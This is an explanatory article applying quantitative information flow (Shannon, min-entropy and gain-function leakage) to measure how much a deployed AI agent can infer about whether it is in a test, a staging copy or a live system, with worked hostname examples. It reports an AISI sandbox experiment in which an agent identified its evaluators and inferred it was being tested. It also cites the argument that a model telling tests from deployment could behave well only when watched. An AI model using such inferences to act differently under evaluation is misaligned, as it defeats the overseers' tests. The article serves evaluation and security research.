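# Measuring how much a deployed AI agent learns about its surroundings with quantitative information flow

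## An agent, its situation and what it observes

Quantitative information flow is the branch of computer security that measures how much an observer can learn about a hidden fact by watching a system at work. The observer is usually a person trying to discover a password or cryptographic key, but the mathematics applies to any observer, including AI agents, which have recently become common. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on computer systems. It often starts a job with little information about its situation. It may be in a test that its developers arranged, on a copy of a company's systems, or on the live systems, and its permissions may be wide or narrow. Some of what it reads as it works is evidence about these facts, and quantitative information flow can measure how much the agent could learn from it.

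### The agent loop

A large language model (LLM) on its own takes in text and produces text. Engineers turn it into an agent by connecting its output to software that can act. Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents plan and carry out multi-step tasks whose outcomes are uncertain, with little or no human oversight.

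*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes one pass of the loop for a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The request goes first to the runtime, the ordinary software around the model. The runtime gathers what it holds for that session, such as the chat history, the user's preferences, long-term memory and descriptions of the available tools. It uses these to assemble a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's words, and sends the prompt and the request to the model. The model writes a next step, perhaps a call to a weather service. The runtime makes the call and appends the result to the list of messages. The model then receives the longer list and writes another step, and this repeats until it has a final answer.

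The list cannot grow forever, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Anthropic describes three ways to work around this limit. The model can summarise a long conversation and start again from the summary. The agent can keep notes in a file outside the window and read them back later. It can also hand parts of the work to sub-agents, each with a fresh context window, which return only a condensed summary. So an agent may lose a clue it found an hour ago, or reread one it wrote down last week.

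*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes an agent's lasting configuration from its passing context. What the agent does next depends on both. The configuration includes the model's parameters, which carry everything the model absorbed in training, such as how engineers tend to name test machines. Information about the current run can come only through the context. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model as acting only on what is in its input window. The window does hold all the model's evidence about the run, but what the model infers from it depends on its training. The system prompt and any retrieved memory also enter the window, so they count as observations, along with tool results.

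### What there is to find out

AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* suggests that an agent can learn quite a lot about its surroundings. AISI is the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to the outside. They blocked its external network access, except for the internal proxies it used to reach language models, and prompted it to discover what it could about how and why it was there.

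The agent identified the institute from domain names in the network configuration and in security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username in the DNS settings, and worked out the cloud provider from hardware identifiers. One call to an internal service returned more than a thousand names of fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of the institute's research. It also concluded that it was in an evaluation. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent kept finding other ways to learn the same facts.

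The researchers had told the agent to look, so the experiment is much better evidence of which clues such an environment contains than of what an agent notices while busy with something else. Still, reading small clues is part of an agent's ordinary work, and it would program worse if it ignored them. Anthropic points out that a file called test_utils.py implies one purpose in a folder of tests and a different one among a program's core logic, and that folder structures and timestamps help an agent in the same way.

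Removing the clues is difficult. AISI warns that an empty environment can itself suggest a test. The task can also suggest one. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably do not yet get in real use. A model that knew this could reasonably become suspicious on reading the assignment, whatever the machine is called.

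### Situational awareness

AI safety researchers call this ability "situational awareness". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) takes the term from the researcher Ajeya Cotra and uses it to mean a model's skill at identifying which parts of its general knowledge apply to itself and to the context it is running in, and at using that knowledge when choosing actions. Models can have this skill to different degrees, and researchers can test for it through behaviour. The term does not refer to awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense.

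*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) gives a stricter definition. A model is situationally aware if it knows in technical detail how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and has this knowledge in a "self-locating" form. The paper explains the last condition with the example of an actor who wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about himself. If the story mentions a medicine the actor must take every day, he will not look for it until it occurs to him that he might be the actor. Likewise, a model could know all about safety tests and not connect that knowledge with the text it is given.

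*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides situational awareness into a model's knowledge of what it is, its recognition of the circumstances it is running in, and its capacity to act on both. The safety concern is mostly about the model recognizing its circumstances. Berglund and colleagues argue that a misaligned model that can tell a test from real use could behave well in the test and badly in real use, and the test would then fail without anybody noticing.

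Berglund and colleagues qualify their second condition by asking only that a model can distinguish the two stages when it is possible to do so, since the stages may look identical from the inside, and then no model could tell them apart. Whether and how far the stages can be distinguished depends on the evidence, which one can study before asking how clever the model is. Most existing tests of situational awareness start instead by putting questions to the model.

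### Prior, channel and posterior

The same question arose in computer security because some leaks are unavoidable. A password checker has to reveal whether a guess was right. *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow* (Américo, Alvim and McIver, 2018) gives the example of an election tally, which rules out some combinations of votes and, if the result is unanimous, exposes every ballot. *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions* (Chatzikokolakis, Alvim and colleagues, 2013) mentions the time a cryptographic operation takes, from which an attacker may learn something about the key. *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the field's aim as giving precise meaning to the intuition that some leaks are small enough to tolerate.

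The model behind the measurements has three parts:

- The **prior** is a list of the possible values of the hidden fact X, with the probability of each before the observer has seen anything. Security papers call X the secret; for an agent it is the situation.
- The **channel** is a table with a row for each situation and a column for each possible observation Y. Each entry is the probability of that observation in that situation, so every row sums to 1.
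- The **posterior** is the prior after the observer has seen one particular observation and revised the probabilities by Bayes' rule. There is one posterior for each observation that can occur.

In security, the observer is an adversary. Here the observer is the agent, but this implies nothing about its intentions. The calculation doesn't depend on motive, so the result is the same for an agent that wants to cheat on a test and one that wants to avoid deleting a customer's data. Operators often want the agent to find out where it is. For example, an agent about to empty a database needs to know whether the database is live.

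The standard model assumes a very well-informed observer. In *Source-level reasoning* (2024), a typical run starts with a prior and a channel that the adversary knows, and the adversary acts on the resulting posterior. Clarkson, Myers and Schneider object in *Belief in Information Flow* (2005) that an attacker's prior is a subjective belief, and that there is generally no reason to assume it is correct. A language model's expectations about where it is running are surely beliefs of this kind. However, the arithmetic is easier to follow if the observer's beliefs are correct.

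### A worked example

Suppose an agent could be in any of four situations. In T it is in a test harness, software that imitates a real job so that developers can see what the agent does. In S it is on a staging copy, a replica of the live system where engineers rehearse changes. In L it is on the live system with low privileges, and in P it is on the live system with administrator rights. In this invented example, half of all runs are tests, a quarter are on staging, and each live situation accounts for an eighth.

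The agent makes one tool call, which returns a hostname, the name a computer goes by on its network. The name looks like that of a sandbox, looks generic, or looks like that of a production (live) system.

| Situation | Prior | Sandbox name | Generic name | Production name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T, test harness | 1/2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| S, staging copy | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| L, live, low privilege | 1/8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
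| P, live, administrator | 1/8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The last three columns are the channel. The test harness never shows a production name, and the live system never shows a sandbox name. The staging copy can show any of the three, because a good replica also copies names.

Three columns of the channel matrix can represent thousands of hostnames without losing information about the secret, as long as all the hostnames in a column lead to the same posterior. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) gives an example of a channel in which two of the four outputs lead to the same posterior. An observer learns the same thing about the secret from either output, so the two count as one observation when measuring leakage.

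Multiplying each row of the channel by its prior gives the joint table, the probability of each pair of situation and hostname:

| Situation | Sandbox name | Generic name | Production name | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| L | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| P | 0 | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.2875 | 0.2125 | 1 |

The bottom row shows how often each kind of name occurs. Dividing each entry in a column by the column's total gives the posterior for that kind of name. For example, after the agent sees a sandbox name, the probability of T is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

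| Situation | Before | After a sandbox name | After a generic name | After a production name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.348 | 0 |
| S | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.348 | 0.235 |
| L | 0.125 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.294 |
| P | 0.125 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.471 |

An agent that sees a sandbox name can rule out both live situations. If it sees a production name, it can rule out the test harness, and P becomes the most likely situation, with a probability slightly below one half. A generic name makes T and S equally likely, so the agent no longer has a single best guess, although it had a clear one at the start.

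### Entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon's information theory supplies the oldest way of boiling these tables down to one number. The Shannon entropy of X measures how uncertain an observer is about it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

The sum is over the situations. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. For the prior in the example, the entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits. This is the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the situation using the best strategy, which is to ask first whether it is T, then whether it is S, then whether it is L. One question is enough half the time, two are needed a quarter of the time, and three are needed otherwise.

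The same formula applies to each posterior. The entropy is 0.72 bits after a sandbox name, 1.84 after a generic name and 1.52 after a production name. The generic name leaves the agent more uncertain than it was at the start. Weighting each figure by how often that kind of name turns up gives the expected entropy after the tool call:

0.5 × 0.72 + 0.2875 × 1.84 + 0.2125 × 1.52 ≈ 1.21 bits

Mutual information is the average fall in entropy, which Alvim and colleagues also call Shannon leakage:

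I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) ≈ 1.75 − 1.21 ≈ 0.54 bits

H(X | Y) is the expected entropy just computed. Mutual information is never negative, even though a single observation can raise the entropy, as the generic name does. It is zero exactly when the observation is independent of the situation, which would happen here if all four rows of the channel were the same. It would reach the full 1.75 bits if each hostname could occur in only one situation. Mutual information is also symmetric, so it can be calculated from the entropy of the hostname instead. The kind of name has an entropy of about 1.49 bits, which falls to 0.96 bits when the situation is known. The difference is again 0.54 bits, and the remaining 0.96 bits come from variation in naming that is unrelated to the agent's situation.

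On average, then, one tool call removes 0.54 bits of the agent's uncertainty, a little under a third of the total. It is hard to tell from this figure whether to worry. The figure is not a probability, so it does not give the agent's chance of naming its situation correctly in one try, which the field calls Bayes vulnerability. The formula also does not distinguish between confusing a test with a staging copy, which may be harmless, and confusing a test with a live system on which the agent has administrator rights. Nor does it measure how much the tool call's output helps the agent decide whether to run the command that wipes the database or stop and ask.

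## Why mutual information misstates the chance of a correct guess

Before 2009, most researchers in the field measured leakage by mutual information. *A static analysis for quantifying information flow in a simple imperative language* (Clark, Hunt and Malacaria, 2007) defines the flow from a program's input to its output as the mutual information between the two, given what the observer already knew. The paper traces the idea to Dorothy Denning, who proposed using information theory to measure flows in programs, and to Jonathan Millen, who proved for one class of systems that mutual information is zero exactly when secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders see.

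The definition is appealing because the initial uncertainty equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. If a program copies the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number to its output, it leaks 5 bits, and 27 bits of uncertainty remain.

In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith described this as an emerging consensus and argued against it. He wrote that if a theory measures a leak as x bits, then x should help to calculate how bad the leak is. Correctly identifying a leak of zero is only a sanity check, because nonzero values must be meaningful too. Smith chose to examine the threat that an observer guesses the secret correctly in one try.

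### Smith's two programs

Smith's argument uses two small programs. Each takes an 8k-bit secret X, with all values equally likely, and produces an output Y.

- The **all-or-nothing program** outputs the whole secret if it is divisible by 8. Otherwise it outputs the number 1.
- The **last-bits program** always outputs the last k + 1 bits of the secret.

Both programs are deterministic, meaning a given secret always produces the same output. The output therefore has no entropy once the secret is known, and the mutual information equals the entropy of the output.

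The all-or-nothing program outputs 1 with probability 7/8, which contributes 7/8 × log(8/7) ≈ 0.169 bits. The remaining 1/8 is split evenly among 2^(8k−3) outputs, each with probability 2^(−8k), which together contribute 1/8 × 8k = k bits. The program's mutual information is therefore about k + 0.169 bits. The last-bits program has 2^(k+1) equally likely outputs, so its mutual information is k + 1 bits.

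With k = 8, the secret is 64 bits long, and the mutual information is 8.17 bits for the all-or-nothing program and 9 bits for the last-bits program. The last-bits program is slightly worse by this measure, but its observer still has to guess the other 55 bits and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁵⁵, about one in 36 quadrillion. An observer of the all-or-nothing program learns the entire secret one time in eight.

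Smith considered whether a theorem could rescue the consensus by turning the remaining entropy into a chance of error. The standard candidate is Fano's inequality, which gives a lower bound on the probability that the observer's one guess is wrong:

P(error) ≥ (H(X | Y) − 1) / log(n − 1)

Here n is the number of possible secrets. With k = 8, the bound on the probability of error is 0.857 for the all-or-nothing program and 0.844 for the last-bits program, while the true probabilities are 0.875 and very nearly 1. The bound is close to exact for the all-or-nothing program, so a general bound can't be much stronger, but it is no use for telling the two programs apart.

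### Averages of logarithms

Mutual information depends on the average remaining entropy, which can vary widely from case to case. After the all-or-nothing program runs on a 64-bit secret, the remaining entropy is zero one time in eight and 63.81 bits the rest of the time, almost as much as at the start. The average is 55.83 bits, close to the 55 bits that remain every time after the last-bits program.

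In all these cases the remaining candidates are equally likely, so the entropy is the negative logarithm of the observer's chance of guessing right. The average entropy is therefore an average of logarithms. The entropy is 0 in the one case in eight where the observer is certain, and nearly 64 in the other seven, where a correct guess is almost impossible. The average is about 56, which is close to the value for the hopeless cases, even though the observer's average chance of guessing right is about 1/8 because of the one certain case.

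An agent's tools could easily behave like the all-or-nothing program. For example, one error message in eight might include the machine's full name, while the rest are uninformative. An operator who cares whether the agent can identify the machine should worry about the messages that name it, regardless of the rest.

Entropy can also be high when some values in a single probability distribution are much easier to guess than the rest. Clark and colleagues imagine a population in which one user in eight picks a password from 256 dictionary words, and the others pick uniformly from all the remaining 56-bit strings. They calculate an entropy of about 50.5 bits. However, an attacker who tries any one of the dictionary words succeeds with probability ⅛ × 1/256, or one in 2,048. A uniformly random password with the same chance of being guessed in one try would have only 11 bits of entropy.

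Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow*, replied that Smith's comparison depends on fixing one prior, which is not part of the program. He instead compared deterministic programs over all priors. One program refines another if it separates every pair of secrets that the other separates. Malacaria proved that, under every prior, the refining program leaks at least as much entropy and gives at least as good a chance of a correct guess. The converses also hold, so if one program ranks at least as high as another under every prior on one of these measures, it does so on the other measure too.

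That result is correct, but it does not settle Smith's example, because neither of his programs refines the other. With k = 8, the all-or-nothing program separates 8 from 520, which end in the same nine bits, but it produces the same output for 1 and 2, which the last-bits program separates. Which program is worse therefore depends on the prior. Someone who wants to know what an agent learned in a particular deployment has a particular mix of situations in mind, so the answer has to include the prior.

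### What mutual information does measure

In Shannon's noisy-channel coding theorem, a sender uses a channel many times, and mutual information gives the number of bits per use that can get through reliably in the long run. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, points out that an observer of a leak usually gets one output, or a few, so a long-run average is the wrong quantity. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, add that even in transmission and compression, mutual information appears in the solution rather than in the definition of the problem. Someone would have to show that it also appears in the solution for security.

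*Privacy engineering through obfuscation* (2023) interprets mutual information as the average number of yes-or-no questions that the observer no longer has to ask. This interpretation is also more accurate for a long series of runs than for a single run. In the hostname example, the agent needs an average of 1.75 questions before the tool call and 1.39 after it, using the best strategy for each kind of name. The reduction of 0.36 questions is smaller than the mutual information of 0.54 bits because an agent can't ask a fraction of a question. If it could ask about a long series of runs together, the reduction per run would approach 0.54.

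There is also a real connection with guessing, but it concerns the number of guesses. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, considers someone who tries the possible values one at a time, starting with the most likely, until one is right. The average number of tries is the guessing entropy:

G(X) = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + …

The probabilities run from largest to smallest. Massey proved that if H(X) is at least 2 bits, then

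G(X) ≥ 2^(H(X)−2) + 1

The proof considers all distributions with the same average number of guesses, A. The geometric distribution, in which each probability is a fixed fraction of the one before, has the greatest entropy among them. If this entropy is at least 2 bits, it is no more than log(A − 1) + 2. Every other distribution with the same average has less entropy, and rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

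Clark and colleagues cite a result of this kind as one possible practical meaning for the entropy that remains after a leak. Such a bound can be quite accurate. Smith applies Massey's bound to the program that copies 5 bits out of 32 and gets an average of at least 2²⁵ + 1 guesses, about half the true average. *Variations on a Theme by Massey* (Rioul, 2021) improves the bound to G(X) > 2^H(X)/e + ½, which holds for any entropy and also applies after an observation. In the hostname example, the tool call lowers the average number of guesses from 1.88 to 1.56, and Rioul's lower bounds for these are 1.74 and 1.35.

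Massey also showed that entropy gives no useful upper bound on the average number of guesses. Suppose one value has probability 0.9998 and the remaining 0.0002 is spread evenly over 999,999 others. The entropy is below 0.01 bits, yet finding the value takes 101 guesses on average, because the search averages about 500,000 guesses when the first one is wrong.

For the same reason, the average number of guesses needed to find the secret can make a bad leak look safe. With k = 8, the average is about 7 × 10¹⁸ guesses after the all-or-nothing program and about 2 × 10¹⁶ after the last-bits program. By this measure the all-or-nothing program looks nearly four hundred times safer, although it reveals the whole secret in an eighth of runs.

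### Bayes vulnerability and min-entropy leakage

Smith's remedy was to start from the security guarantee he wanted and define the measure to fit it. The Bayes vulnerability of X, which Smith calls simply vulnerability, is the probability of the most likely value:

V(X) = max p(x)

This is the chance that an ideal observer guesses X correctly in one try before seeing anything. In the hostname example it is 0.5, because the best guess is the test harness, T.

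After seeing an observation y, the observer should guess whichever situation now has the highest posterior probability. The posterior vulnerability averages the chance of success over the possible observations:

V(X | Y) = Σ p(y) × max p(x | y)

The sum is over observations and the maximum is over situations. Since p(y) is the same for every situation, it can go inside the maximum, where Bayes' rule turns p(y) × p(x | y) into the joint probability p(x, y):

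V(X | Y) = Σ max p(x, y)

So we can calculate posterior vulnerability without the posteriors, by adding up the largest entry in each column of the joint table. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) derives the same sum as 1 minus the Bayes risk, the smallest probability of error that any guessing strategy can achieve.

In the hostname example, the largest entries are 0.4 for a sandbox name, 0.1 for a generic name and 0.1 for a production name. The posterior vulnerability is their sum, 0.6.

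To express the change in bits, Smith uses min-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of vulnerability. Min-entropy leakage is the amount by which it falls:

Leakage = log V(X | Y) − log V(X) = log(0.6 / 0.5) ≈ 0.26 bits

The tool call multiplies the agent's chance of correctly guessing its situation by 1.2. Clark and colleagues describe an attacker who knows that a password is one of eight equally likely words and gets one login attempt. The mutual information is almost the same as for the tool call, about 0.54 bits, but the result of the attempt doubles the attacker's chance of guessing the password, from 1/8 to 1/4. The min-entropy leakage is therefore 1 bit.

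Smith's definition averages the chances of a correct guess before taking the logarithm. Braun and colleagues note that researchers had not agreed on how to define min-entropy after an observation, and that many leaned towards averaging the entropies of the separate posteriors. With that definition, switching from Shannon entropy to min-entropy would leave the all-or-nothing program's measured leakage at only 8.17 bits, because its posteriors are uniform and the two entropies are equal for a uniform distribution.

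Braun and colleagues also propose an additive version, the posterior vulnerability minus the prior one, which is 0.1 for the hostname. The difference is useful alongside the ratio because the ratio does not show how large the chances are. A password checker that tests one guess against a random 64-bit password leaks one bit by Smith's measure, nearly four times as much as the hostname, but it raises the attacker's chance only from 2⁻⁶⁴ to 2⁻⁶³.

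Min-entropy leakage has since become the usual starting point. Smith (2011) surveyed the theory several researchers had built on it, and *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of Aarhus University course slides, calls it the consensus definition.

### Counting outputs

For a deterministic system and a uniform prior, the calculation becomes very simple. If there are n equally likely secrets, the prior vulnerability is 1/n. Every entry in the joint table is either 1/n or 0, so the largest entry in the column of any possible output is 1/n. With m possible outputs, the posterior vulnerability is m/n. The ratio is m, and therefore

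Leakage = log m

Here the leakage depends only on the number of possible outputs, not on what they look like or how often each one occurs. With k = 8, the last-bits program has 2⁹ possible outputs and leaks 9 bits, the same as its mutual information. The all-or-nothing program has 2⁶¹ + 1 possible outputs and leaks about 61 bits. It therefore leaks about 52 bits more than the last-bits program, although their mutual information differs by less than a bit.

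Smith then applied the new measure to another program, which always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret. It has 2⁶¹ possible outputs, so it also leaks 61 bits.

| Program, with k = 8 | Mutual information | Min-entropy leakage | Chance of a correct guess | Average number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 8.17 bits | about 61 bits | 1/8 | 7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Last bits | 9 bits | 9 bits | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁶ |
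| All but three bits | 61 bits | 61 bits | 1/8 | 4.5 |

The all-or-nothing program and the program that hides three bits give an observer the same chance of guessing the secret in one try, but Smith concedes that they are not equally dangerous. With eight tries, an observer of the program that hides three bits is certain to succeed, while an observer of the all-or-nothing program still has a chance of barely more than one in eight. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the all-or-nothing program may be worse, because its observer knows when it has the answer and can guess only then. Smith finds it hard to say which program should get the higher leakage figure without knowing more about the attack, and defends the one-guess measure as addressing a basic concern rather than giving a complete account.

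### What the measure assumes

An observation adds to min-entropy leakage only if it changes the observer's best guess. An agent that ignored the hostname and always guessed T would be right half the time. A sandbox name makes the agent more confident in T, but it would have guessed T anyway. After a generic name, T is still as good a guess as any. The chance of a correct guess rises from 0.5 to 0.6 only because production names make the agent switch from T to P, the live system with administrator rights.

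A cruder tool that reported only whether the name looked like production would therefore leak the same 0.26 bits, but its mutual information would be 0.35 bits instead of 0.54. The lost information can still be useful, since a sandbox name rules out both live situations and a generic name does not. *Privacy engineering through obfuscation* notes that the leakage measure essentially disregards what leaks about the less likely values.

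The restriction to one try limits the measure little when the secret is very hard to guess. Smith observes that m tries succeed with probability at most m times the vulnerability, so such a secret remains hard to guess in a handful of tries. This bound is of little help for an agent with only four possible situations, but the chance of success in two tries is still easy to calculate by adding the two largest entries in each column instead of using only the largest. Two tries would succeed with probability 0.75 before the tool call and 0.86 after it.

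The guess also has to be exact. Lecture slides from École Polytechnique state this assumption explicitly, giving the observer 1 for naming the secret and 0 for anything else. After a production name, the agent's best guess is P, which is right 47% of the time. In another 29% of cases, the agent is on the live system with low privileges. It is then right that its actions are real and wrong only about its permissions, but it still scores 0, the same as if it were on the staging copy. *Measuring Information Leakage using Generalized Gain Functions* (Smith, 2012) accounts for such near misses with a gain function, a table of how much each guess is worth in each situation.

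## Gain functions: valuing what the agent can do with what it learns

Mário Alvim, Konstantinos Chatzikokolakis, Catuscia Palamidessi and Geoffrey Smith introduced gain functions in a 2012 paper, to cover observers whose goal is something other than guessing a secret exactly in one try. The paper won a test-of-time award in 2024, according to Zarrabian and Sadeghi's *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024).

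A gain function starts from a set W of things the observer could do. For each w in W and each situation x, g(w, x) is how much w is worth in x. Early papers call w a guess about the secret. In *An axiomatization of information flow measures*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2019) call it an action and put almost no restriction on what it can be. This broader definition suits an agent better because W can then include running a command and asking a human for permission.

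### From gains to leakage

Suppose the agent from the hostname example has to delete old records from a database. In the test harness (T) or on the staging copy (S), it can go ahead. On the live system, with low privileges (L) or administrator rights (P), a mistake would do serious harm. Asking a human first is safe in all four cases, but slow.

| Action | T | S | L | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act freely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
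| Ask first | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Before the tool call, T has probability 0.5 and S has 0.25, so acting freely has an expected gain of 0.75. Asking first has an expected gain of 0.6. An ideal observer takes the better of the two, and its expected gain is the g-vulnerability:

V_g(X) = max over w of Σ p(x) × g(w, x)

The sum is over situations. The term comes from security, where a high value is bad for the owner of the secret. For an agent, the value is the best result it can expect.

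After an observation, the agent can choose again. The posterior g-vulnerability averages the best expected gain over the possible observations, and as with Bayes vulnerability, the joint table is enough to calculate it:

V_g(X | Y) = Σ over y of [max over w of Σ p(x, y) × g(w, x)]

In the sandbox column of the joint table, acting freely contributes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and asking contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In the generic column, acting contributes 0.2 and asking 0.1725. In the production column, acting contributes 0.05 and asking 0.1275, so the agent should ask. Adding the larger figure from each column gives 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1275 = 0.8275.

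The g-leakage compares the two vulnerabilities in one of two ways:

Multiplicative g-leakage = log [V_g(X | Y) / V_g(X)] = log (0.8275 / 0.75) ≈ 0.14 bits

Additive g-leakage = V_g(X | Y) − V_g(X) = 0.8275 − 0.75 = 0.0775

All of the improvement comes from production hostnames, which appear in about a fifth of runs and make the agent stop and ask. If the agent knew its situation for certain, it would act freely three quarters of the time and ask otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.9. So the hostname provides slightly more than half of the largest improvement any observation could bring.

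### Kinds of gain function

The simplest gain function gives 1 for naming the situation exactly and 0 for anything else. Its g-vulnerability is the Bayes vulnerability, so min-entropy leakage is a special case of multiplicative g-leakage.

Other gain functions let the observer name a set of situations and give 1 if the true one is in the set, and 0 otherwise. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2016) calls these binary. They differ only in which sets the observer may name. If it may name any set of up to k situations, it has k tries. For example, k is 2 for an agent that holds four passwords, each valid in one situation, and can try two before the system locks it out. If the agent may name only T or everything else, it is guessing a property of its situation, in this case whether it is in a test.

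A gain function can also give partial credit for near misses. We could give 1 for the exact situation, 0.5 for an answer that is right only about whether the system is live, and 0 for any other answer. The best answer may then be one that is never true. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give the example of a secret location that is equally likely to be at any corner of a square. If the gain falls with distance, the best guess is the centre, which is 0.71 side lengths from the secret, while a corner is 0.85 side lengths away on average.

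Finally, wrong answers may carry a penalty. Suppose the agent gains 1 for naming its situation correctly, 0 for naming it wrongly, and 0.5 for declining to answer. It should then answer only if it is more than 50% sure.

The hostname has a different value under each of these gain functions:

| Task | Before | After | Difference | Log of ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the exact situation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 bits |
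| Name it in two tries | 0.75 | 0.8625 | 0.1125 | 0.20 bits |
| Say whether it is a test | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.68 bits |
| Name it, with credit for near misses | 0.625 | 0.731 | 0.106 | 0.23 bits |
| Name it or decline | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.38 bits |

The hostname leaks much more about whether the agent is in a test than about which of the four situations it is in, even though anyone who knows the exact situation also knows whether it is a test. Both guesses start with a 50% chance of success. Seeing a production hostname can make the agent certain that it is not in the test harness, but still leave it with less than a 50% chance of naming its situation.

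The option to decline changes which names are useful. An agent that has to answer benefits only from production names. If it can decline, it benefits from sandbox names instead, because it answers T when a sandbox name makes it 80% sure and declines otherwise.

Gain functions also settle the comparison that Smith found hard, between the all-or-nothing program and the program that hides three bits, which have the same min-entropy leakage. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues point out that the program that hides three bits leaks more to an observer with three tries, and that the all-or-nothing program leaks more if wrong guesses are penalized. Three tries succeed with probability 3/8 against the program that hides three bits and barely more than 1/8 against the other. For the second claim, suppose again that declining to guess is worth 0.5. Knowing all but three bits is then useless, because a guess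 that is right one time in eight is worth less than declining. An observer of the all-or-nothing program guesses only when it knows the secret, and its expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.5625.

### When the best action never changes

Now suppose the agent only has to say whether it is in P (on the live system with administrator rights) and gets 1 for a right answer. Before the tool call, its best answer is no, which is right 87.5% of the time. No is still the best answer after a sandbox or generic name, and even after a production name, which raises the probability of P from 12.5% to 47%. Because the best answer never changes, the g-vulnerability stays at 0.875 and the leakage is zero.

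A leakage of zero is correct for this task, even though the production name has nearly quadrupled the probability of the most dangerous situation. An agent that only has to say yes or no, and for which both kinds of error are equally bad, does no better with the hostname than without it.

The 2014 paper by Alvim and colleagues describes a medical test with the same feature. One person in 125 has cancer. The test is positive for 90% of people who have it and 7% of people who do not. A positive result raises the probability of cancer from 0.8% to about 9%, so the best guess is "no cancer" whatever the result. The min-entropy leakage is therefore zero, even though the test is useful to doctors.

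Alvim and colleagues then weight each correct answer by the reciprocal of its prior probability. After scaling, a correct "cancer" is worth 1 and a correct "no cancer" is worth 1/124. Before the test, both answers have the same expected gain, 1/125 or 0.008. With the test, the better answer is "cancer" after a positive result, which contributes 0.0072 to the expected gain, and "no cancer" after a negative result, which contributes 0.00744. The total is 0.01464, or 1.83 times the expected gain before the test, so the leakage is log₂ 1.83, about 0.87 bits. They prove that no non-negative gain function gives a larger ratio for this test.

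The same weighting makes a correct "yes, this is P" worth seven times as much as a correct "no", and the hostname then leaks 0.74 bits about P instead of zero. A much smaller factor would also make the leakage positive. After a production name, the probabilities of P and not-P are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.1125, so the agent should switch its answer to "yes" once a correct "yes" is worth more than 1.125 times a correct "no". A leakage of zero can therefore depend on a precise assumption about the stakes, and anyone who reports one should check how much the gains can change before the leakage is no longer zero.

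An average over observations can also hide a single observation that matters a great deal. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025) defines leakage for the output an observer actually receives, as well as for the average.

### Ratios and differences

For a fixed prior and gain function, the ratio and the difference rank two tools the same way. Both compare the posterior vulnerability with the same starting value, so the tool with the higher posterior vulnerability leaks more by either measure. The two measures can rank tools differently when the starting values differ.

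Alvim and colleagues give the example of a database of 1,000 users, each with a random 10-bit password. A program picks a user at random and reveals that user's password. If the observer wants to guess the entire database, its chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. The ratio is 2¹⁰, so the leakage is 10 bits, but the observer still has practically no chance of succeeding. If any one user's password is enough, the gain function gives 1 for a correct pair of user and password, and the observer's expected gain rises from 2⁻¹⁰ to 1. The ratio and leakage are the same as before, but the difference is about 0.999, compared with less than 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰ for the whole database.

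An observer who wants one particular user's password falls between the two. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues calculate a leakage of 1.016 bits for this case. The observer's chance of success roughly doubles, from just under 0.001 to just under 0.002, because the program picks the right user only one time in a thousand.

The difference can also mislead. Alvim and colleagues note that a rise from 0.000001 to 0.300001 is far more significant than one from 0.4 to 0.7, although both differences are 0.3. They suggest that, roughly, a leak is significant only if both its ratio and its difference are large.

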